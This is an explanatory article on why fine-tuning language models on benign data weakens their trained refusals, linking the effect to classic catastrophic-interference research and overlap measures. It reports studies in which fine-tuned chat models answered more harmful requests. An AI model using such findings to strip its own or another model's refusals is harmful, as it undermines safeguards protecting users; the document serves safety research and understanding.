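# Representational overlap and the loss of trained refusals when language models are fine-tuned

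## How new learning overwrites old learning, and what a trained refusal is

A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests often refuses fewer of them after it is trained further on something else. Developers use this further training, called fine-tuning, to turn a general chat model into, say, a tutor or a customer-service assistant. Refusals can decline even when the training data is an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers with no harmful content.

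Cognitive scientists have studied similar losses since 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a small neural network completely forgot one set of sums while learning another. They called this catastrophic interference, also known as catastrophic forgetting. "Interference" alone means any damage, including milder cases, that learning new material does to performance on material learned earlier. Many researchers attribute the damage to overlap, meaning that old and new material use the same parts of the network. They developed this explanation using networks with a few dozen units. It is much less clear whether it also explains why a model with billions of weights stops refusing, partly because "overlap" has come to mean several different things.

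The first well-known demonstration in language models came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch (a single pass) on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5. The rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

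Other benign datasets besides Alpaca also weakened refusals. After training on Dolly, another general instruction set, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. After training on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images, Llama 2 went from 0% to 18.8%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra epochs did not necessarily do so. Both models complied with some kinds of harmful requests, such as those about malware or fraud, more often than others after training on each benign dataset.

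By the standard of 1989 this is interference, but it is not catastrophic. More than two thirds of the answers still scored below 5 in the worst of these cases, and the models kept their general abilities. (Deliberately harmful training data did far more damage in the same study.)

Qi and colleagues offered two guesses about the cause. The model may simply be forgetting its safety training, as the small networks forgot their sums. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training one weakens the other. If forgetting is to blame, the content of the new data should matter only through the weights it changes, and chess problems could in principle do as much harm as cheerful answers to household questions. If the tension is to blame, the harm should come from data that teach compliance. Fine-tuning on Alpaca cannot separate the two explanations, because the dataset is both new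 material and extensive training in compliance.

### What a trained refusal is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and revises these lists layer by layer, drawing on the tokens that came before. It then uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate lists are the model's hidden states, and the pattern an input produces in them is that input's representation.

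Training on a huge body of text makes a model fluent but doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers add refusals through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Direct preference optimization uses such comparisons without the second model. Meta trained Llama-2-7b-Chat with instruction tuning and repeated rounds of human feedback on safety data.

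All of these methods slightly change the model's weights. The trained refusal is stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, though a company may also put a separate filter around its model. Interpretability researchers have linked refusal to a low-dimensional direction in a model's activations, so it may occupy little of the activation space.

Benign fine-tuning then moves these weights again. Each training example consists of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training looks for the weight change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the target answers most probable:

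$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This sum includes only the new examples. If none of them contains a refusal, the sum is the same whether or not the old refusals survive, so nothing in the objective protects them. The remaining question is why a weight change that serves some other purpose should affect refusals at all, when the model has billions of weights that training could change instead.

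Qi and colleagues obtained the Llama 2 results above with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Many developers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. At rank 16, these contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Even so, a low-rank change can be large along the few directions it has. If refusal also depends on only a few directions, and the two sets overlap, LoRA could do considerable damage to refusals.

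Measuring the loss is less simple than it looks. A common yardstick is the attack success rate, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines as the share of harmful test prompts to which the model gives an answer that a judge, itself a language model, labels unsafe:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer}}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}$$

The term "attack success rate" is a little misleading for benign fine-tuning, which involves no attacker. The rate starts near zero in a well-trained model and can level off after as few as 100 harmless fine-tuning examples. The harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues is a different measure because it does not count answers that the judge scores 4 out of 5, so 16% on one measure is not equivalent to 16% on the other.

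The measured loss of refusals also depends on how refusals are counted. A simple method is to search the answers for stock phrases of apology. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) rejects this method because it misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on the model's writing style. Some refusals that seem lost could therefore just be worded differently. The paper's test is typical of recent practice. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion weights, trains with LoRA on 2,000 school mathematics problems, and a language model from another family then judges its answers to 420 harmful prompts. The test also includes 350 harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

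### The network that forgot its sums

McCloskey and Cohen's network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. It learned by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight contributes to an error and adjusting it slightly to reduce that error. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and described how it coded its inputs. Each of the two digits in a sum had twelve input units, three of them active at a time, and the remaining four input units represented the arithmetic operation. Digits one apart shared two of their three active units. If a single unit marked addition, then 1+3 and 2+3 shared six of their seven active input units.

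The network first learned the 17 "one's" facts (1+1 to 1+9 and 2+1 to 9+1) until it got them all right. Then it trained only on the 17 "two's" facts. Its score on the one's facts fell from 100% to 57% after one trial of the new set and to 30% after two. The score was 20% within five trials, 1% after ten, and 0% by the fifteenth.

None of the new facts contradicted the old ones (2+3=5 is consistent with 1+3=4), which makes the experiment a plausible model of benign fine-tuning, where the new data do not contradict the refusals either. The sums 1+2 and 2+1 belonged to both sets, so the network was still practising them, but its answers to these also got worse in the first trials.

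McCloskey and Cohen tried to prevent the forgetting by varying the number of hidden units and the learning rate, freezing some of the weights and, in another simulation, training the network for longer on its first task. None of these changes helped enough. When Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the arithmetic experiment with 16 problems in each set, the average number of correct answers on the one's facts fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the two's, and to 2.8 after five. They got similar results with 13, 25 or 50 hidden units.

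People forget less than neural networks do when they learn something new. The usual comparison is a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, described in *APECS* (McLaren, 1993). Volunteers learned an adjective for each of eight nonsense syllables, such as "regal" for "dax", until they could recall all eight. They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, until they scored more than 90%. When asked for the first list again, they still recalled about half of it. Control groups suggested that the drop was not due to time alone.

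McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same task, with extra input units to mark which list it should answer from. Its recall of the first list fell to nearly zero. Given "dax" and the marker for the first list, such a network produces the adjective from the second. The human result is even more striking because the two word lists, unlike the sums, paired the same cues with different adjectives.

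Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that the schedule was artificial. No child does all the one's problems, then all the two's, and never sees the one's again; school worksheets mix old problems with new ones. This is a good objection about psychology, but it doesn't make the result less relevant to fine-tuning, where such a schedule is normal. The model goes through safety training first, then trains on a block of Alpaca data with no refusals deliberately mixed in.

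A score of zero also does not show that nothing is left. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a second measure, savings, which Hermann Ebbinghaus had used to study his own memory in the 1880s. Savings is how much faster a person relearns lost material than they first learned it. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their network on the one's facts for 40 epochs, then on the two's for another 40, then on a mixture of the one's and a new set, the three's. If the one's facts had vanished, the network should have learned both sets at the same speed. Over the first 25 epochs of the mixture, it made significantly fewer errors on the one's. A fresh network trained on the same mixture showed no such difference, so the one's facts were not just easier.

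During relearning, the network went from 12.5% correct to 86.3% in three epochs and 97.5% in five. These figures probably exaggerate the savings, because over the same five epochs the network did about equally well on the three's, which it had never seen. Much of the early jump must therefore come from general practice at addition. The evidence for savings proper is the gap that opened later between the relearned problems and the three's.

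A larger network that read words aloud behaved similarly. After it had learned 2,897 words, 20 extra trials on PINT made it worse at TINT, which is spelled almost the same but has a different vowel sound. Two trials on TINT then brought the error for that word below its original level.

An attack success rate measures test error, like the network's score on its old sums. It doesn't measure savings, the reduction in training needed to relearn something. Two fine-tuned models could answer the same share of harmful prompts, but one might start refusing again after a few examples of refusals while the other needed all of its safety training repeated.

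### One step of learning, worked through

The mechanism is visible in a very small case. Take the weights $w$ that lead from the hidden units to a single output unit. An input produces hidden activity $h$, and the output is $f = w \cdot h$, the inner product: multiply each activity by its weight and add up the results. If the correct output is $y$, the error is $e = f - y$, and training tries to reduce the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. The slope of this loss with respect to the weights is $e\,h$. One training step on a new item, with learning rate $\eta$, therefore changes the weights by

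$$\Delta w = -\eta\, e_{\text{new}}\, h_{\text{new}}$$

An old item, which plays no part in this step, has the output $w \cdot h_{\text{old}}$. Since $w$ has changed, that output changes as well:

$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} = -\eta\, e_{\text{new}}\, (h_{\text{old}} \cdot h_{\text{new}})$$

The old item enters the formula only through the inner product in the brackets. Suppose $h_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, the learning rate is 0.1 and the error on the new item is 1. If $h_{\text{new}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the inner product is 0.6 and the old output falls by 0.06. If $h_{\text{new}} = (0, 1)$, the two patterns are orthogonal (at right angles), so the inner product is zero and the old output does not change.

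The shift of 0.06 comes from a single training step, and later steps add to it. Each step in this example removes a tenth of the error that remains on the new item, so the next shift is 0.054, the one after that is 0.0486, and by the time the network has mastered the new item, the old output has moved by 0.6. A smaller learning rate would shrink each step, but the network would need more steps and the total would still be 0.6. This is probably part of why adjusting the learning rate helped McCloskey and Cohen so little.

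New learning can overwrite old learning even when one set of weights would fit both. Suppose the weights start at $(1, 0)$, which gives the old item its correct output of 1. The new item's output is 0.6 but should be −0.4. Training on the new item alone ends at the weights $(0.4, -0.8)$, which give the new item its correct output but reduce the old item's output to 0.4. The weights $(1, -1.25)$ are correct for both items. Training that alternates between the items finds these weights, and the network in the word-pair task likewise learned both lists perfectly when it practised them in alternation. When training uses one item at a time, nothing directs the weights towards values that fit both.

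Unlike in the toy case, the earlier weights in a real network change too, so $h_{\text{old}}$ itself drifts. Also, in networks like McCloskey and Cohen's, the standard hidden unit has an activity between 0 and 1 but never exactly 0, so the inner product of two patterns is always positive and there is always some interference.

For a deep network the same reasoning runs through gradients. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. After one small step on the new material, the loss on the old material changes by approximately

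$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, (\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}})$$

When the inner product is positive, the two tasks require similar weight changes, so a small step on the new task also improves performance on the old one. When it is negative, the step makes performance on the old task worse, and when it is zero, the step has almost no effect on the old task.

This formula has a blind spot. Material that a network has learned perfectly calls for no weight change at all, so its gradient is zero and the predicted damage is zero, whatever comes next. The old item in the worked example was in just this position, and its output moved anyway. Its loss went from 0 to 0.0018 after the first step, which is easy to miss, and to 0.18 by the end. A measurement near zero at the start of fine-tuning is therefore rather weak evidence that well-learned refusals are safe. The formula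 for outputs does not have this problem. Its general form replaces the two hidden patterns with the gradients of the two outputs:

$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, e_{\text{new}}\, (\nabla f_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla f_{\text{new}})$$

### Three things that go by the name of overlap

In the toy case, the only overlap to measure was the inner product of two hidden patterns. In a large network, that quantity splits into several measures, and researchers have called all of them "overlap".

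Representational overlap is the closest to the toy case. It is the degree to which two inputs or tasks use the same hidden units, or the same directions in the space of activations. Gradient overlap is the inner product of the weight changes that two examples or tasks call for. The two are related, and the learning rule that McLaren gives for a layer with many outputs shows how. The change in a weight is the learning rate times the error signal at the output unit times the activity of the hidden unit. Multiply the changes for two items together, add up over all the weights in the layer, and (leaving the learning rate aside) the result is a product:

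$$\text{gradient overlap} = (\text{overlap of error signals}) \times (\text{overlap of hidden activity})$$

If the hidden patterns are orthogonal, the product is zero and a training step on one item does not affect the other, at least through this layer. But two items can share most of their hidden activity and still not interfere if their errors arise at different output units. Whether shared activity leads to interference or useful transfer depends on what the two tasks require of the shared units.

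Data similarity is a cruder measure. Researchers usually take the hidden states that a model produces for the examples in two datasets and compute the cosine between them, which is the inner product after scaling each list of numbers to length one. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This measure is practical because anyone who can run the model can compute it before training. But it contains no error signal, and studies often take it from a single layer, so two datasets could have low similarity and still require conflicting changes elsewhere in the network.

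Studies relevant to lost refusals measure different kinds of overlap. One early remedy for catastrophic forgetting reduced overlap in hidden activity by making items share fewer units. Some experiments on language models compare datasets, and others compare weight updates. The account built on small networks concerned hidden activity, so a weak link between data similarity and lost refusals would not refute it. Similarly, an update that is orthogonal to some safety direction in the weights may still come from examples whose hidden states closely resemble those of a harmful request.

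## French's eight-unit network: less overlap, less forgetting

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), the cognitive scientist Robert French called catastrophic forgetting "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations" and predicted that less overlap would mean less forgetting. A distributed representation encodes each item in the activity of many hidden units, each of which also helps represent other items.

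French compared two extremes. A look-up table stores each item in its own row, so adding a row never damages an old one, but it can't handle items it doesn't contain. An ordinary backpropagation network can respond sensibly to unfamiliar items because similar items share hidden units, but new learning damages old learning through those same units. French wanted a representation between the two, which he called semi-distributed. Each item would use a few units, enough for the network to generalize but too few to overlap often with those of other items.

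A backpropagation network nowhere near its capacity can lose everything it has learned after learning a single new item, so French did not think the networks were running out of room. That would have been crosstalk, an already known effect in which a distributed memory garbles its contents once they exceed its capacity. Extra practice doesn't prevent the loss. According to French, a network trained on a pair of patterns for 1,000 cycles forgets the pair as quickly as one trained on it for 100.

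### Two memories with little overlap

French thought a middle course might be possible because of two existing designs. One was Pentti Kanerva's 1988 sparse distributed memory, which stores strings of 1,000 bits. There are $2^{1000}$ possible strings, but the memory has only a million locations, each with its own 1,000-bit address and a row of 1,000 counters. To store a string, the memory selects every location whose address differs from the string in at most 450 bits. Two random strings differ in about 500 bits, and a difference of 450 or less is rare enough that only about 1,000 locations (0.1%) are selected. At each one, the memory adds 1 to a counter where the string has a 1 and subtracts 1 where it has a 0. To read the string back, it adds up the counters for each bit across the same locations and treats a positive total as a 1.

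Two unrelated strings share only about one of their thousand locations, so storing one hardly disturbs the other until the memory fills up, at somewhat fewer than 100,000 strings. By then each location holds the mixed traces of nearly a hundred strings, and the memory starts to lose old strings and also fails to store new ones. A backpropagation network, by contrast, learns the new material well and loses only the old.

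The other design was ALCOVE, John Kruschke's model of how people learn categories. Each hidden unit has a fixed position in the space of possible inputs, and its activity falls exponentially as the input gets farther from that position. Each unit responds only to a small region, called its receptive field. A new input far from the old ones activates different units and barely changes the old weights, but a new input close to an old one changes them much more. Widening the receptive fields makes the representations more distributed and increases interference.

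### How French measured overlap

French's measure, activation overlap, is the average activity that two patterns share. For each hidden unit, take the smaller of its two activities, then average over all $n$ units:

$$\text{activation overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min(a_j, b_j)$$

French's example has four hidden units. One input produces the pattern (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). The smaller activities for each unit are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They add up to 1.2, and dividing by the four units gives an overlap of 0.3. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero, and the network can give them separate outputs without interference. French suggested that interference is directly proportional to overlap.

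The two patterns in his example are nearly the same, even though their overlap is only 0.3. Their cosine is 0.99, and the first pattern's overlap with itself is only 0.325. In the single-output case worked through earlier, training on the second pattern until its error was gone would change the first pattern's output by 89% as much as the second's. Activation overlap is low whenever most units are barely active, even if the same few units are active for every item. This weakness in the measure caused no obvious trouble in 1991, but it did in French's later work.

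### Activation sharpening

Standard training has no step that reduces overlap, so French added one, which he called activation sharpening. It makes the $k$ most active hidden units slightly more active and all the others slightly less active:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(1 - A_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{for the } k \text{ most active units}$$

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,A_{\text{old}} \quad \text{for the others}$$

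Here $\alpha$ is the sharpening factor, which French set to 0.2. With $k = 1$, the pattern (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.16, 0.08, 0.92, 0.08). These new activities are only targets, and the network has to change its weights to produce them. For each item, the full procedure is:

1. Feed the input forward to the hidden layer and record the activities there.
2. Sharpen the $k$ most active units with the two formulas.
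3. Treat the difference between the recorded and the sharpened activities as an error, and backpropagate it to adjust the weights between the input and hidden layers.
4. Feed the input forward again, this time all the way to the output.
5. Backpropagate the output error in the usual way.

The network repeats these steps throughout training, and the sharpening continues even after it has learned an item. French therefore expected extra practice to make an item harder to unlearn, as it does in people. He reported no test of this.

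Sharpening protects old learning because the weights of nearly inactive units hardly change. The weights leading out of a hidden unit change in proportion to its activity, so for the same error they change 18 times as much when its activity is 0.9 as when it is 0.05. The weights leading into a nearly inactive unit also change little, because a standard hidden unit barely responds to small changes in its input when its activity is near zero. If a new item strongly activates only two of the eight units, learning it mostly changes the weights of those two, which mainly disrupts old items that rely on the same units.

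A new item's pattern doesn't start out sharpened, however, so the network has to sharpen it before learning the item does much damage to the old ones. French recommended a learning rate of 0.2 or less with a relatively high sharpening factor, and in preliminary experiments he found that lower rates reduced forgetting. In the earlier worked example, a lower rate only spread the same damage over more steps. With sharpening, the extra steps give the new pattern time to move away from the old ones.

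### Eleven associations and one more

French's test network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. He trained it on eleven associations, continuing after it had learned them, then taught it one new association and tested it on one of the original eleven. The largest error on any output unit was almost always above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is completely wrong, and the average error was above 0.5. He then counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn the old association, and averaged the count over twenty runs.

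The table shows his results and two figures that help explain them: the number of different sets of $k$ units that can be chosen from eight, and the chance that two such sets, picked at random, share at least two units.

| Units sharpened ($k$) | Cycles to relearn | Possible sets of $k$ units | Chance of sharing two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 330 | – | – |
| 1 | 81 | 8 | 0% |
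| 2 | 53 | 28 | 4% |
| 3 | 175 | 56 | 29% |
| 4 | 326 | 70 | 76% |
| 5 | 346 | 56 | 100% |

Sharpening two units cut relearning time by more than four fifths. Sharpening four or five gave no benefit, and sharpening more than five made relearning significantly slower than in the standard network. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so if some standard networks were still relearning then, their true average is higher than 330 cycles.

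Two opposite effects produce the U shape. With only one unit sharpened, there are eight possible patterns for eleven associations, so at least three associations have to reuse a unit that another already has. With many units sharpened, there are plenty of patterns, but they overlap more. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, reported that sharing even two active units may erase the older of two patterns almost completely. By that standard, two random patterns with four active units each would interfere seriously about three times in four.

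French's rule of thumb was to sharpen the smallest number of units that allows more patterns than there are items to learn. For eight units and eleven items that number is two, which also worked best in his experiment. If the number of items is unknown, he suggested sharpening about $\log n$ of the $n$ hidden units, drawing on David Willshaw's work on crosstalk. He said that how many units to sharpen was still an open question, and a single small network is weak evidence for either rule.

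French's main claim has better support, though it is also limited. He measured the activation overlap of the eleven original items at each setting, and less overlap generally went with faster relearning. But all the settings used the same small network, and sharpening changes more than overlap because it adds a second weight change at every step.

Sharpening improved savings, the speed at which the network relearned old items. Robins (1998) pointed out in *Solutions to the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem* that it doesn't stop new items from disrupting old ones. In a language model, the equivalent would be fine-tuning that still made the model answer harmful requests but let a developer restore its refusals with less retraining.

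### Why a bigger hidden layer doesn't help

Murre's work also explains why McCloskey and Cohen gained so little by changing the number of hidden units. He taught ten random patterns, one after another, to networks with either 5 or 20 hidden units, and the larger networks forgot slightly more. In a standard network, roughly half the hidden units are active for any pattern, so doubling the layer doubles the number of active units and makes two patterns even more likely to share at least two of them. Spare units protect old learning only if training stores new items in them.

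Modern networks don't seem to separate their representations automatically either. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, neuroscientists trained several kinds of network, including transformers, to predict the next sensory input in a task that mice had learned. In the mice, identical sights at different stages of the task came to produce nearly orthogonal patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. The transformers predicted accurately, but they developed such patterns only when the researchers made orthogonality part of the training objective. Accurate prediction only requires a network's activity to differ between situations along the few directions that the output layer uses, so the rest of the activity can overlap.

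### Does less overlap mean worse generalization?

French thought that sharpening would probably reduce the network's ability to generalize, and he called the trade-off between forgetting and generalization inevitable. Generalization works best when the network uses as much information as possible to turn an input into an output. Sharpening loses information because it forces the input through a narrow set of hidden patterns.

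The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky disagreed. French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* summarizes the theoretical analysis and several simulations that Lewandowsky presented at a 1993 workshop. He concluded that whether generalization suffers depends on how a method reduces overlap. He found that sharpening a backpropagation network reduced interference without harming generalization. Sharpening makes the final weights more robust but doesn't change how each hidden unit responds to its input. In models whose hidden units have fixed receptive fields, removing the overlap between those fields did harm generalization. On this view, narrowing the receptive fields in a model like ALCOVE would harm it too.

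French replied in 1994 that Lewandowsky had looked at the wrong quantity, because the overall level of output activity can stay the same while its pattern changes radically. French imagined a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and five outputs that learns three items, with the target outputs 10000, 00100 and 00001. If sharpening gives each item its own hidden unit, the second and fourth output units learn to stay off for every input. Only three outputs can then vary in response to a new input, compared with five in a standard network, so the sharpened network will confuse some inputs that the standard one could tell apart.

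This reply is inconclusive. The second and fourth output units were off in every training example, and it isn't obvious that their faint activity in a standard network would count as useful generalization. French was also describing a limiting case, in which every hidden unit is fully on or fully off, and he didn't measure accuracy on new items. His argument about capacity is stronger. A network with ten hidden units and one-unit sharpening has only ten distinct hidden patterns, so it will struggle to learn fifteen categories. Murre had also found that sharpened networks often run a rather high risk of never fully learning their first list, because items within the list collide.

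### The mavericks in Congress

Sharpening failed on a larger set of items in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (French, 1994), which used 1984 voting records from the United States Congress. A network with 16 input units, ten hidden units and one output unit learned to identify the party of 50 members from their votes. French then invented ten "mavericks", Republicans who voted like Democrats on six key issues or the reverse. After learning the mavericks, the network had completely forgotten the original 50.

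This is a particularly hard case because the mavericks resemble members the network already knows but require the opposite answer. French had told the workshop that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combines with a large output error, and the mavericks produce both. The network took significantly longer to relearn the 50 members when its representations were sparse than when they were more distributed, even though sharpening was supposed to help by reducing the overlap. With four units sharpened, relearning took as long as it did with standard training.

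French explained this failure by looking at the average hidden patterns. With two units sharpened, activation overlap between Democrats and Republicans was low, but mainly because most units were nearly inactive for both parties. What little activity remained was in the same few units. When training on the mavericks changed those units' weights, the network got worse at classifying members of both parties, and very few other active units could compensate. Lack of capacity can't easily explain the failure, since the network had only two parties to tell apart.

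Activation overlap can mislead badly, because it can be the same for identical patterns and opposite ones. If two items in a ten-unit layer both fully activate the same single unit and no others, their activation overlap is 0.1, although the patterns are identical. If one item instead sets the first five units to 0.9 and the rest to 0.1, while the other does the opposite, the overlap is also 0.1. In the single-output case, correcting the output for one item would change the output for the other by the same amount in the identical pair, but by only 22% as much in the opposite pair.

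French concluded that separation, meaning how far apart two patterns are, was the real cause of the improvements he had credited to low overlap. Well-separated patterns always have low overlap, but the reverse isn't always true. He called separation a very good predictor of forgetting, although he left the supporting analysis out of the paper. Later evidence also counts against his original measure, activation overlap. HackerNoon's *Why Adam May Be Hurting Your Neural Networks Memory* compares several measures of forgetting and recommends testing at least retention and relearning. It recommends pairwise interference, which tracks how learning one item changes performance on another, only when a task rules those tests out. It chose this measure because it agreed with the two tests more closely than activation overlap did.

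### Distributed but well separated

French now wanted hidden patterns that used many units but still differed clearly. His first method, prototype biasing, used a separate network to learn a typical hidden pattern, or prototype, for each target output. Training then pulled each new item's hidden pattern towards its prototype and away from the previous item's pattern. The push away was stronger the more the two items' target outputs differed.

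Context biasing, the method in the 1994 paper, drops the second network and keeps the push. The network remembers the target output and the hidden pattern of the previous item. After an ordinary training step on the new item, the method compares the two hidden patterns unit by unit and exaggerates the differences:

$$A_{\text{new}} \rightarrow A_{\text{new}} + \alpha\beta\,(1 - A_{\text{new}}) \quad \text{if } A_{\text{new}} \ge A_{\text{previous}}$$

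$$A_{\text{new}} \rightarrow (1 - \alpha\beta)\,A_{\text{new}} \quad \text{if } A_{\text{new}} < A_{\text{previous}}$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ is the share of bits in which the two target outputs differ, not the sharpening factor, and $\beta$ is a constant, usually 0.2 or 0.5. In the voting task, $\alpha$ is 1 when the two members belong to different parties and 0 when they belong to the same one. With $\beta = 0.2$, a unit whose activation was 0.3 for a member of one party and is now 0.6 for a member of the other gets a target of 0.68. A unit that went from 0.5 to 0.4 gets a target of 0.32. As in sharpening, the network then adjusts the weights between its input and hidden layers to move the activations towards these targets.

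Under standard training, the average patterns for Democrats and Republicans used the whole hidden layer but were not very well separated. Context biasing kept the patterns spread across the layer and made them more separate. It cut the time needed to relearn the original 50 members by more than half, and the network also learned them somewhat faster initially.

This supports French's idea that separation matters more than sparseness, although the evidence comes from a single dataset with two categories. He also found, in preliminary results, that relearning times stayed about the same when he presented all the Republicans before all the Democrats. This is slightly puzzling because the party changes only once in that order, so the rule should rarely have applied.

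Robins's criticism of sharpening also applies to context biasing, which shortened relearning but did not prevent the loss. Robins found similar hidden patterns, distributed but well separated, in networks that had no special rule for producing them. He trained a network with four hidden units on measurements of 30 irises of one species and then on 20 irises of another, mixing in a few old items as it learned each new one. This mixing, called rehearsal, prevented the loss but changed which units represented the old irises. The two most active units were the same before and after in only 11 of 50 runs. Sharpening instead strengthens whichever units are already active, and Robins suggested that a network may need more flexibility than this to find representations that fit both old and new items.

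## Does pretraining protect a network from forgetting?

The small networks described so far mostly began with random weights, so they had learned nothing before their first list of sums or words. A language model has already learned from a huge body of text before its safety training begins. In 1993 the psychologists Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington argued that a fair simulation of a memory experiment should give the network some relevant knowledge beforehand, because people bring a lifetime of it. When they trained networks on such knowledge first, catastrophic interference virtually disappeared.

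Hetherington presented the pretraining method at the 1993 workshop that French summarized. The network first trains on a large body of items of the same type as those in the sequential task, then learns the new items in sequence, as a network without pretraining would. The pretrained network's hidden patterns for the new items were closer to orthogonal, and French credited this reduced overlap with almost eliminating the forgetting. Unlike activation sharpening, pretraining needed no extra rule to push the patterns apart. The result supports the overlap explanation and suggests that severe interference may be peculiar to networks that start with no training.

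Hetherington measured forgetting by savings, or how much faster a network relearns lost material than it learns new material. It is easier to do well on this measure than on a test of what the network still gets right, and networks without pretraining can do well on it too. For example, when Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained an arithmetic network, it relearned the sums it had lost faster than it learned new ones.

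Some forgetting is deeper than this, even in animals. Rats in one timing experiment learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, so they showed no sign of savings. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. Learning before the sequence began seems to have mattered, much as McRae and Hetherington argued for networks.

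### Less overlap, or less to learn?

A naive network's hidden patterns overlap heavily before any training. Hetherington and Seidenberg's network started with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3, and a sum activated about seven input units. Each hidden unit therefore received the total of about seven small random numbers, which is usually close to zero. A standard hidden unit responds to an input near zero with an activity near 0.5. At the start, the hidden patterns for two sums would have a cosine of roughly 0.96 if the sums shared only the plus sign, and about 0.99 if they shared six of their seven active inputs. Training on the first list separates these patterns only as much as is needed to learn that list.

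The single-output case from the first section shows how much this could matter. If training continues until the error on a new item is gone, the old item's output changes by

$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} = -\,e_{\text{new}}\,\frac{h_{\text{old}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}$$

When the two patterns are equally long, the fraction is their cosine. If the starting error is 1, the old output moves by 0.96 when the cosine is 0.96, but by only 0.2 when the cosine is 0.2.

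But pretraining can also shrink the other factor, the starting error. A network trained on many sums will often come close to the right answer for a new one. If its error on the new sum is 0.2, learning that sum moves the old output by at most 0.2, even when the two hidden patterns are identical. A smaller starting error can therefore give the same protection as less overlap.

Hetherington found less overlap in pretrained networks, so the first route is real, but it is less clear how much of the benefit came from it. Separating the two routes would require new items on which the pretrained and naive networks start with equally large errors.

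If a small starting error were enough to prevent forgetting, training a chat model on things it already does well should be nearly harmless. Llama 2's chat model could already answer ordinary instructions before Qi and colleagues trained it on Alpaca, and it still lost refusals. This result isn't decisive, because Alpaca's answers differ in wording and style from the model's own, and training would also have changed the model to match them.

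### Why the domain has to be regular

The protection that McRae and Hetherington found depends on the domain having a lot of internal structure. Addition has plenty, because one rule covers every sum and a network can learn most of it from a random sample of sums. The word pairs in Barnes and Underwood's experiment have very little, because no amount of practice with other pairs would reveal that "dax" goes with "regal". The network would therefore start each new pair with a large error, and only better-separated patterns could protect the old ones.

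Hetherington and Seidenberg's last simulation shows how well a network can retain old material in a regular domain. They again taught addition, but phased new problems in while phasing old ones out. Each set had 13 problems that appeared in no other set. Each stage lasted ten epochs, except the last, which they followed for longer. The table shows how many times per epoch the network practised each set.

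| Stage | One's | Two's | Three's | Four's | Five's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 5 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Introducing the two's caused a small loss on the one's, followed by a rapid recovery. The same happened with the three's and four's, though the loss was noticeably smaller with the four's. In the last stage, the network no longer practised the one's. After 35 epochs of this, or 2,730 trials on other problems, it still answered an average of 11.8 of the 13 one's correctly (91%). Under the strict schedule, where practice on the one's stopped as soon as the two's began, the score had fallen to 2.8 out of 16 after 80 trials.

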